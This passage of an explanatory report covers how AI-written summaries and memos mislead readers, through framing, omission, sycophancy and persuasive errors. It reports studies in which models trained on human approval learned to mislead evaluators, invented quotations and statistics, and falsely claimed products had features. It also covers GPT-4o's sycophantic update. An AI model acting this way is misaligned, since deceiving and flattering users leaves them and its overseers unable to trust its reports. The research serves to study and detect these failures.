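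A summary can also misrepresent its sources by relying too heavily on some of them. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* reports that Amazon's summaries gave too much weight to products' fake reviews. Sellers who probably used fake reviews got more positive summaries than other sellers with similar ratings, and their sales ranks improved more after Amazon introduced the summaries. The researchers had to infer which products had fake reviews, and some other change at the same time may have improved those sellers' ranks. But the result is a rare sign that distorted summaries affect what people buy outside an experiment.

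### Whether the distortion changes decisions

Alessa and colleagues tested readers only after the first version of their paper. They recruited 70 people to read either original product reviews or models' summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals.

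The university's article describes this as customers being "32% more likely" to buy. The difference is 32 percentage points, which makes them 62% more likely in relative terms (84/52 = 1.62), so the article has the same ambiguity as "halves the risk". The choice of examples is a bigger problem for anyone applying the result. The researchers picked extreme changes of framing, such as from negative to positive, which were rare in the first version's data. The experiment shows that a reversed summary changes what people say they would buy, but a typical summary probably has a much smaller effect. The models were also small or old by 2026 standards.

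*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that tested selection directly. Each of 2,004 people saw a mock page of search results about one of four debated health topics, with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits had more favourable attitudes (d = 0.25) and those who read about harms had less favourable ones (d = 0.27). If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen reader of a benefit summary would be more favourable than a randomly chosen reader of a harm summary about 64% of the time.

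The effects on people's intentions and policy support were weaker. Harm summaries changed both, but the changes from benefit summaries could have been due to chance. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle moved attitudes slightly further, which is some evidence that emphasis has an effect, but it made no significant difference to intentions or policy support.

Readers who learn of a real harm should think less of a product, so a change of attitude isn't necessarily an error. The experiment shows that a one-sided selection changes people's attitudes even when they can see other search results. Showing that it misleads them would have required topics on which the full evidence clearly favours one side.

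### Slanted writing assistants

Framing can also influence the person who writes the memo. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two groups got suggestions from GPT-3 as they typed. The model was instructed to argue in favour of social media for one group and against it for the other. Afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of people who wrote without help (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinions the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19).

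The slant wasn't hard to see for someone looking for it. Independent judges read a sample of the assistant's suggestions one at a time, and found that 86% of the complete sentences supported the intended side. Yet only 10% of the writers who agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% noticed. (The researchers asked about prior opinions only at the end, and the assistant had already influenced the answers a little.)

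Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some got autocomplete suggestions in favour of testing, and some saw the same arguments as a list before they began. The suggestions moved opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. Reading a memo is more like reading the list, so the larger effect is a poor guide to how far a slanted memo would move the official who receives it. It is more relevant to what might happen to an analyst who drafts a memo with a slanted assistant.

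About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. But they had chosen to ignore the suggestions, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that researchers lack a detailed account of how suggestions bring new ideas into the writing, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her experiments couldn't identify how the suggestions change writers' opinions.

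In both projects, researchers told the models to take sides, so the results show what a slanted assistant can do. An ordinary assistant may be less slanted, or slanted differently on each topic. The questions also had no agreed answer, so neither project measured how often readers missed errors.

### Warnings before and after

The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether it helps to warn people about the assistant's bias. The researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people on the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and weeks later had them write about the topic. They warned some participants before the writing task and others straight afterwards. Dolan reports that neither warning reduced the shift in people's opinions. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete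 doesn't just change how you write*.

The press accounts differ about what the warning said. Naaman describes telling people that the AI would be biased, while Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The difference matters because a notice about mistakes tells people to look for false statements, and an argument can be one-sided without containing any. About three-quarters of the participants who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

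Even a reader who has been clearly warned of bias has to work out which way the text leans, how far, and which arguments are missing. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) distinguishes noticing that a suggestion is wrong from noticing that one's whole sense of the problem has changed. Requarth argues that experts are good at the first but not necessarily at the second. He cites an experiment in which estate agents valued houses after seeing asking prices that researchers had altered. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students, but the agents mostly denied it. He also points out that nobody has tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts.

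Some warnings may still work. Zhang and colleagues tested a panel that showed readers how many of a text's claims someone had verified, and it greatly reduced belief in fabrications. The equivalent for a one-sided memo would be a list of the facts it leaves out, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Agreeing with the person who asked

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It becomes a framing problem when the user's question contains an assumption. If the health director asks for a memo on why the reminders worked, a model can give five plausible reasons without addressing whether the reminders worked. The official who receives the memo may not know what the director asked.

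Sycophancy can also make readers trust a text more. Requarth describes a study in *Science* in which 11 models endorsed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Participants trusted the agreeable answers more, and often described the models that gave those answers as "objective" or "fair". Similarly, Jakesch and colleagues found that writers who shared the assistant's opinion were the least likely to notice its slant.

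Knowing about the flattery may not help much. In a 1997 experiment by Fogg and Nass, which Requarth also describes, a computer praised people's performance in a guessing game. Those who knew that the praise had nothing to do with how they had played still rated their own performance and the computer's competence higher than people who got neutral feedback did.

A researcher can test whether the question caused the fault by giving a model the same clinic data with three requests: explain why the reminders worked, explain why they failed, and assess whether they worked. Models' answers vary between attempts, so she should repeat each request many times. If the recommendation changes with the request even though the data are the same, the model has accepted the request's premise. She can then give readers the memos with or without the original request at the top. If readers who see the request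 reject more of the unsound memos without rejecting more of the sound ones, hiding the request helped the unsound memos get past readers. Asking for the best case for reminders is fine as long as the memo's readers know that was the request.

### What to count as neutral

All writing involves selecting and ordering facts, and a memo that mentioned everything about the ten clinics would be useless. So a researcher needs something to compare a memo with before calling it slanted.

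| Baseline | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The source document | A summary of one text | The source may itself be slanted |
| A panel of experts | Deciding which facts matter to a decision | Experts may disagree, or share a slant |
| The spread across independently written versions | Several analyses of the same data | It shows what is usual, not what is right |

Alessa and colleagues compared summaries with the source document. This is a simple test, but a summary that faithfully reflected a set of fake reviews would pass it. The test also doesn't work for a memo that draws on 40 sources, because there is no single text to compare the memo with.

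Experts can say which facts a decision depends on, but the researcher has to ask them the right question. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label text for paltering and similar faults, agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jakesch's judges, who only had to say which side a sentence supported, reached 0.76 on a similar scale. These were ordinary participants and the tasks differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that a concrete question such as "Does the memo say what happened at the other clinics?" will probably get more consistent answers than "Is the memo misleading?"

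For the last baseline, a researcher could give 20 analysts the same clinic records and have each write a memo without seeing the others'. If 18 of them mention the clinics without reminders on the first page, a model's memo that omits them there is unusual. If only nine do, the omission is ordinary practice, though it may still be a mistake. Estimates from 20 memos are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for 18 out of 20 runs from about 70% to 97%. Twenty memos from one model couldn't replace the analysts' memos, because they would probably share whatever slant the model has.

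The panel is the best starting point for missed errors, because the question is whether a missing fact would change the decision. The experts should list the necessary facts before they see any memo. The independent versions can then show whether models omit those facts more often than people do.

### How to detect the route

The most direct way to test the effect of wording and emphasis is to write two versions of a memo with the same facts but opposite slants. One opens with the fall at the ten clinics, and the other opens with the identical fall elsewhere. The researcher randomly assigns each reader a version and compares the share of each group that approves the programme. She doesn't need to decide which version is neutral, because two groups given the same facts should make the same decisions on average.

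As in the test of polish, she also needs programmes that work and programmes that don't, to find out whether a favourable frame hides errors or only makes readers more willing to approve. She should start with memos that models wrote for real offices and write the opposite version of each.

To find omissions, someone should list the facts the memo ought to include before reading it, since the memo may influence what seems worth asking. For a programme like the reminders, the list would include the change at participating clinics, the change at other clinics, how the department chose the clinics, the cost and any harm to patients. For the drug, it would include the original risk, the absolute change and the side effects. Two people then independently mark each fact as prominent, buried or absent in the memo.

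The checklist shows what is missing, but not whether the omission misled anyone. To find out, the researcher has to ask readers what they believe happened to missed appointments at the clinics without reminders. She asks after they have decided whether to approve the reminders, because asking earlier would draw their attention to the omission. The figures below are invented.

| What readers saw | "They fell less, or not at all" | "They fell just as much" | "I don't know" | Approved |
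|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the programme, but no memo | 30% | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| Memo without the table | 65% | 5% | 30% | 70% |
| Memo with the table on page five | 50% | 25% | 25% | 55% |
| Memo with the table on page one | 10% | 85% | 5% | 25% |

In this example, 65% of people who read the memo without the table hold a false belief about clinics it never mentions, compared with 30% of people who saw no memo, so the memo has given many readers that belief. The researcher can measure the effect of the omission by adding the table on page five, and the effect of emphasis by moving it to page one. If most readers of the memo without the table had instead answered "I don't know" and 70% had still approved the programme, those readers would have known that they lacked the comparison, and the researcher would need to ask why they approved the reminders without it.

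## Whether training on human approval makes errors harder to spot

A model that accepts the director's premise may have learned to do so from human ratings. If training on those ratings also favours errors that raters miss, the official is reading a memo with mistakes like those other people have already missed.

Developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model that can already write answers. People compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The first model then writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the first model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

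### Correctness, approval and the proxy

The reminder memo is correct if its figures support its conclusion, but human approval only requires that a person with limited time thinks they do. Paying people to judge every answer during training would cost too much, so training directly optimizes only a proxy for their judgment, the reward model's score.

When a model gets a high proxy score but low human approval, people can see the problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summarising model that earned high automatic scores for summaries people could barely read. High approval with low correctness is harder to notice, because the people who would need to spot the errors are the same people who approved the output.

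Some arithmetic shows when training rewards looking right. Suppose a share q of a model's answers are right, and raters accept right answers at rate H and wrong ones at rate F. Then:

approval = q × H + (1 − q) × F

If half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 80% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, the model's approval rate is 62.5%. Getting ten more answers in every hundred right raises that rate by 3.5 percentage points. Making wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 55% of them, raises it by 5 points. With better raters, who approve only 5% of wrong answers, getting ten more right adds 7.5 points, which is more than the 5 points gained by raising approval of wrong answers to 15%.

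The result also depends on what the model can learn. If it has no way of finding the right answer, q can't rise, and training can only improve how its answers look.

This problem comes from raters consistently preferring some feature of the text, not from their random mistakes, which no feature of the text predicts. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that models are overconfident because raters prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one full of qualifications, but it reports no experiment of its own. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out formal conditions under which a bias in the ratings leads to a bias in the reward, and then to a change in the model's behaviour.

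There is some evidence that ratings are systematically biased. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistencies tended in one direction in two collections of ratings. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But harmfulness is often a matter of values, so this doesn't show that raters favour factual errors.

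### Testing people before and after the training

Wen and colleagues tested the argument on people, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

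The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One was task-specific and had learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments about such passages. The other was general and had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. For programming, there weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

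In the programming data, the correlation between the two-test rule and people's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63). True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

The evaluators were 10 students with Python experience and 35 experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

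| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained with the task-specific reward.

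These figures also help separate discrimination from acceptance bias, although the paper doesn't report d′. Approving more wrong answers raises both the approval rate and the evaluators' error rate, while approving more right answers raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. If the share of correct answers stayed constant, the change in right answers approved, as a share of all answers, is the change in approval rate minus the change in error rate, divided by two. That gives a fall of 4.8 points with the task-specific reward, a rise of 1.0 with the general one and almost no change for programming, while wrong answers approved rose by 8 to 14 points. So evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just readier to accept everything.

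The readers and programmers also kept checking. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. This differs from the usual account of fluent prose, in which readers check less.

Wen and colleagues compared individual answers from before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one answer but ended up supporting the other. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented quotations and statistics more convincing. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and some passed all the tests that evaluators wrote.

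As a check, the researchers also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and false acceptance increased far less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests the choice of reward matters, and reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make errors more convincing.

### What the reward model never saw

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that, in the question-answering experiment, the reward models were given the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. This is a serious problem for the results because arguments couldn't be scored against the story, only on whether they sounded right.

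The model that was learning to answer also had too little information, because the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% of them didn't contain enough to determine the answer. So q in the formula above could hardly rise. When they ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter (A or B) about 98% of the time.

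They then repeated the training for one of the three settings, questions with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

Because the critics made several changes at once, they also tested the new model and the step-by-step reasoning with the old, shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from supplying the full stories. But accuracy didn't fall in this version either, which is hard to reconcile with the critics' statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for the original pattern. The choice of model or the reasoning step must have contributed to the original decline in accuracy. Flat accuracy alone also doesn't rule out the training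 as a cause of the problem, since the original claim was that approval rises while correctness stays the same.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would find the repaired model's remaining errors easier or harder to catch. Its accuracy shows that training on approval can make answers more correct when the model has the facts, but a model that is right 72% of the time could still be very convincing when it is wrong.

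The original authors replied that the missing information was part of the design. They argued that human raters often can't read a long document before judging an answer, and that the judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. They accepted that leading laboratories could afford to train on longer texts, but said many other companies could not.

This point has some merit, since the official doesn't read the clinic records before judging the memo. But the original paper's evaluators had the story and three minutes to search it, while the reward model didn't have the story at all. The critics add that judges in the earlier research had other help in telling good arguments from bad. The reply also doesn't explain why the model writing the answers should lack the story. A table in the original paper's appendix lists inputs that don't include it, but the paper presents this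 setup as standard practice and never discusses the omission or its consequences.

The critics' case is weaker for programming. They found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They didn't train a corrected version, so the effect of those limits is unknown.

The original human results still stand as measurements, and people did accept many more wrong answers from the trained models. For the questions, however, those results describe a situation where neither the model nor its automatic judge could find out the truth. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) fairly cites the paper for the claim that RLHF *can* make outputs more convincing without making them more accurate, but the experiment gives little idea of how often ordinary RLHF does so.

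### A shopping assistant rated before the parcel arrives

*Machine Bullshit*, the paper on paltering, provides a second piece of evidence. Liang and colleagues compared their shopping assistants before and after RLHF and varied what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted.

| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | Claimed the product had it, after RLHF |
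|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |

These figures are for Llama-3-8b, and Llama-2-7b showed a similar pattern. When the researchers asked the models separately whether the product had the feature, their answers hadn't deteriorated in the same way. Training seems to have changed what the assistants told customers much more than what they could work out from the product information.

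A language model imitating human feedback supplied all the ratings that produced this change. The trained assistants came from an earlier project, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which had Llama-3.1-70B play the customer and compare conversations. Another model, o3-mini, labelled the assistants' outputs for paltering, unverified claims and two other faults. People checked only samples of its labels, and on paltering it matched their majority verdict 70% of the time. In a second check, 89–96% of individual verdicts agreed with o3-mini, but those participants had first read its reasoning, which probably influenced them.

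The faults increased much more on the shopping task than elsewhere. The paper reports that paltering rose 57.8% there, compared with 7.9% on a broader set of scenarios and 4.1% on political questions, so a model trained to please shoppers may not become as misleading when it writes policy memos.

The earlier project also varied when the simulated customer gave a rating. In the ordinary version, the customer rated the conversation straight after it ended. Satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell, until the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. In the other version, the customer learned whether the product had the required feature before giving a rating, and satisfaction and value rose together. Because the *RLHS* method changed what the rater knew and kept the rest of the training similar, this is good evidence that training on approval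 causes the harm when raters can't yet see the result.

The assistants made more false claims after the training, but that isn't evidence that errors became harder to spot. A customer who can see only a price can't detect a false claim about a television's resolution, before the training or after it. The official, by contrast, can check claims against the table on page five.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

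A real product has also gone wrong after training on approval. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

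The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

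The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had reacted well. If training on approval rewards a fault, a test that measures approval is unlikely to reveal it.

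The episode shows that a developer can mistake approval for quality, even with many other measures available. It doesn't show that the model's errors had become hard to spot, because the problem was obvious within three days of release. The episode also involved ordinary users' ratings of their own conversations. Chandna and colleagues distinguish these from ratings by paid annotators, who have less reason to enjoy flattery.

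### Evidence on current models

Both experiments used small models that are now old. The closest evidence on recent models concerns sycophancy. In a 2026 analysis quoted on Willison's AI blog, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people had asked its model Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These rates don't measure whether users missed factual errors, and the analysis didn't compare Claude with a version that had no RLHF.

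No repeat of the human test on a 2026 model seems to be available, though one may exist. The older result would poorly predict the outcome of a repeat, because training has changed. OpenAI describes combining many signals, including whether answers are correct, and the programming and question-answering models became much less misleading when they were rewarded for correctness. Correctness is easier to reward in mathematics or code than in a policy memo, so any remaining effect of training on approval may be largest in the analysis that is hardest to check.

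### Fewer errors, but harder ones

Even if people do catch a smaller share of a model's errors after training, that wouldn't prove the model had learned to persuade. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors, of which readers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 30%. If training removes 70 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else, the share that readers catch falls from 78% to 50%, even though the remaining errors are no harder to spot than before.

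| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 78 | 22 | 78% |
| After training | 10 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 50% |

The share of errors that readers catch has dropped by more than a third, although each remaining error is as easy to see as before. Readers are better off, since they now miss 15 errors instead of 22. A researcher who looked only at the last column would conclude that the model had become more deceptive.

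Wen and colleagues guarded against part of this by calculating false acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The reading questions had two possible answers, so both versions had chosen the same wrong one, and the trained model's argument must have made that answer more acceptable. But an argument can become more convincing either by adding something misleading, such as an invented statistic, or by losing a flaw that used to alert readers, such as a paragraph that defends the other answer.

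The precaution helps less with programming, because two wrong programs can contain different mistakes. The model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, and evaluators also relied on simple tests, so the training removed the failures that people were most likely to find. Wen and colleagues note that the trained model also made fewer of the common errors that evaluators looked for first.

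This explanation can still hold even though the trained model wasn't correct more often, because a program can have several bugs. Suppose 100 wrong programs each contain one subtle bug, and 80 of them also contain an obvious one. If evaluators catch each kind independently at the rates above, they will accept about 20 of the programs. If 70 of the obvious bugs are then removed, all 100 programs are still wrong, but evaluators will accept about 64. In this case the surviving errors do leave people worse off, because a program with one bug can do as much harm as a program with two and is more likely to be accepted.

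This explanation doesn't fit the tangled code so well, because removing an obvious bug needn't make a program harder to read. Both processes may have been at work, or the limit on program length may have made the code tangled.

### An experiment that separates the two explanations

A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish errors that are inherently harder to spot from errors that the model presents more convincingly. To separate them, a researcher could collect wrong analyses from the model before and after RLHF, and reduce each to its data, its conclusion and the faulty step between them. Both versions of the model would then write up every error as a memo. As with the polished memos, people who know the error would confirm that each memo still contains it.

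The figures below are invented, and give the share of wrong memos that readers would accept.

| | Old errors, old writing | Old errors, new writing | New errors, old writing | New errors, new writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the easy errors have gone | 22% | 22% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the writing has become more convincing | 22% | 50% | 22% | 50% |

A before-and-after study measures only the first and last columns, which are the same in both rows. The explanations can be distinguished by the two middle columns. Detecting a difference as large as 22% versus 50% would take only about 42 independent judgments per column, but a mixture of the two causes would produce smaller differences and require more judgments. As in the test of polish, both versions should also write up sound analyses.

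Invented evidence needs a separate test because it is distinct from both the original error and the writing style. If the trained model adds a fictitious survey to support its conclusion, the researcher should test the memo with and without the survey. Otherwise she might mistake the effect of the false evidence for an effect of the model's prose.

To find out whether approval is the cause, she would also need to train the models herself. She could train some copies of one model on the verdicts of people given three minutes, others on the verdicts of people given an hour and the source documents, and others on whether the work was actually correct. Every copy should have the full documents, which the question-answering experiment lacked. She should train several copies under each rule, because a single copy might pick up a habit by chance. If hurried approval teaches models to hide errors,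 the new writing should raise false acceptance most in the copies trained on three-minute verdicts.

Finally, she should count how many wrong memos readers accept for every 100 memos, sound or wrong, that each model writes. A county choosing between two models needs that number more than the share of errors caught, because readers may accept fewer wrong memos from a model with rare but subtle errors than from one with frequent but obvious ones.

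## Finding the cause when a flawed report has been accepted

Counting accepted errors can help a county choose between two models, but it can't explain why an official approved a particular memo. Suppose the county has extended the reminders to every clinic, and a year later an auditor notices the table on page five and wants to know why the official approved the memo.

Before he speaks to anyone, he should write down what a reader would have had to do to find the error, which in this case was to compare two rows of the table. He can then ask whether they compared those rows, because someone can spend an hour on a memo's references and never look at its table.

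### Whether anyone checked

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three things that studies often treat as one: whether a reader thinks an answer may be wrong, whether she checks it against another source, and whether she relies on it. Of the 18 studies it lists, nearly all measured reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined suspicion. An auditor starts with the same gap, because the file shows that an official approved the memo but not whether she doubted or checked it.

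Records can show part of how the memo was reviewed. Many document systems log who opened a file, when and for how long, and a saved spreadsheet would show that someone had rerun a calculation. The investigator should interview the official who accepted the memo before telling her what was wrong with it, because afterwards she may find it hard to remember how it first looked to her.

| What he finds | What it suggests |
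|---|---|
| She had the memo open for four minutes and never reached page five | She didn't check |
| She spent 40 minutes on it and opened six of the references | She checked, but not the step that was wrong |
| She asked the model that wrote the memo whether its conclusion was sound | She had a doubt, but didn't consult another source |
| She opened the table and recalculated the fall at the ten clinics | She checked the right page and still missed the error |

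The third row is based on a laboratory study, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In it, 77 people worked with a GPT-4 chatbot on three tasks: ranking survival equipment, summarising a science article and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers, 11 in the summary and 20 in the travel advice, and had told it to defend them if anyone objected. In the ranking task, the logs of nine people showed a long pause before they typed to the chatbot. Liu and colleagues interpret this as hesitation that ended in accepting its answers.

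A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, copy and paste, so the researchers could compare people who kept many of the errors in their final answers with people who kept few. While planning the trip, those who kept many typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the pasted text. Grouping people by the errors they kept partly guarantees this difference, since anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes its errors.

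In the summary and travel tasks, some people read the task page before turning to the chatbot, a pattern that never appeared in the groups with high overreliance. One of them described already having "a rough outline in my mind". These people may have been more conscientious, so we can't conclude from the logs that reading first would help others. All participants were also told to use the chatbot and had only 15 minutes per task.

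### Habit, workload or the memo itself

If the official never opened the table, the auditor still has to find out why. The official may rarely open tables, she may have had no time that day, or this memo may have looked too finished to need checking.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) offers some evidence for the last possibility. ("Fluency" here means skill in using AI.) The company analysed 9,830 conversations with its model Claude from one week in January 2026. In about 12% of them, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in these conversations than in the others, and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

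Anthropic suggests that people may treat work that looks finished as if it were finished. Alternatively, it suggests that factual accuracy may matter less for many artifacts, such as an app's layout, or that people may check artifacts elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The analysis can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares different conversations about different tasks and only covers checks that users mentioned to Claude.

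The auditor can make a closer comparison using the official's own records. Suppose the official opened the tables in only 3 of the last 20 memos she approved, regardless of who wrote them or how polished they were. Then not checking is her habit, and rewriting this memo would probably have changed little. If she opened the tables in 14 of 20 rough memos but only 3 of 20 polished ones, something associated with polish is a more likely cause, though the polished memos may also have been about less important programmes.

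He should also look at what else she had to do that day, because Ibrahim and colleagues list limited time and attention among the causes of overreliance. An official with 15 memos to approve by five o'clock may have chosen reasonably which ones to read closely.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The term describes the official's behaviour but doesn't identify which step failed.

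The same problem affects trials that measure only the result. *Trust or Verify?* by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) is the protocol for a trial of automation bias among 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. The results paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

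Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations were altered in three cases. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so scores may have fallen further among those who did.

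The trial is good evidence that wrong advice leads trained physicians to perform worse than they do with correct advice. It doesn't show that they skipped checking, because some may have consulted another source and still missed the error. It also doesn't show that the course was useless. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every participant had taken it, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

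Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. The auditor should therefore find out how the official treats memos from colleagues before concluding that she trusts machines too much.

### What experience protects against

An older study shows how far experience helps. According to Sánchez, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

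| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups did about equally well. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the images wrong. Part of each group's accuracy gap between correct and wrong suggestions reflects help from the correct ones rather than harm from the wrong ones. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than in clinical systems, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

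The suggestion was only a rating on a scale, so neither eloquent writing nor a long bibliography persuaded the radiologists to follow it. Readers can defer to a system that has recently been right even when it gives them very little text. The model's previous memos may therefore have mattered more to the official than anything in this one, and the auditor should find out how good they were.

More recent evidence also suggests that experience protects readers, but it is limited. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave only 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast-imaging cases, and found a strong protective effect of more advanced training (an odds ratio of 0.09). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong AI output more often, and that people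 deferred more when an answer was harder to check. Experience may therefore protect readers mainly by making checks quicker. The official's degree in statistics would help her check the table, but not a claim about how patients remember appointments.

Experienced readers can also miss problems that an AI system doesn't flag. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A memo's list of caveats might have a similar effect. After reading that the trial was short and covered few clinics, the official may assume that nothing else is wrong. No experiment here tested this, but the auditor could do so by deleting the list.

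### Six versions for fresh readers

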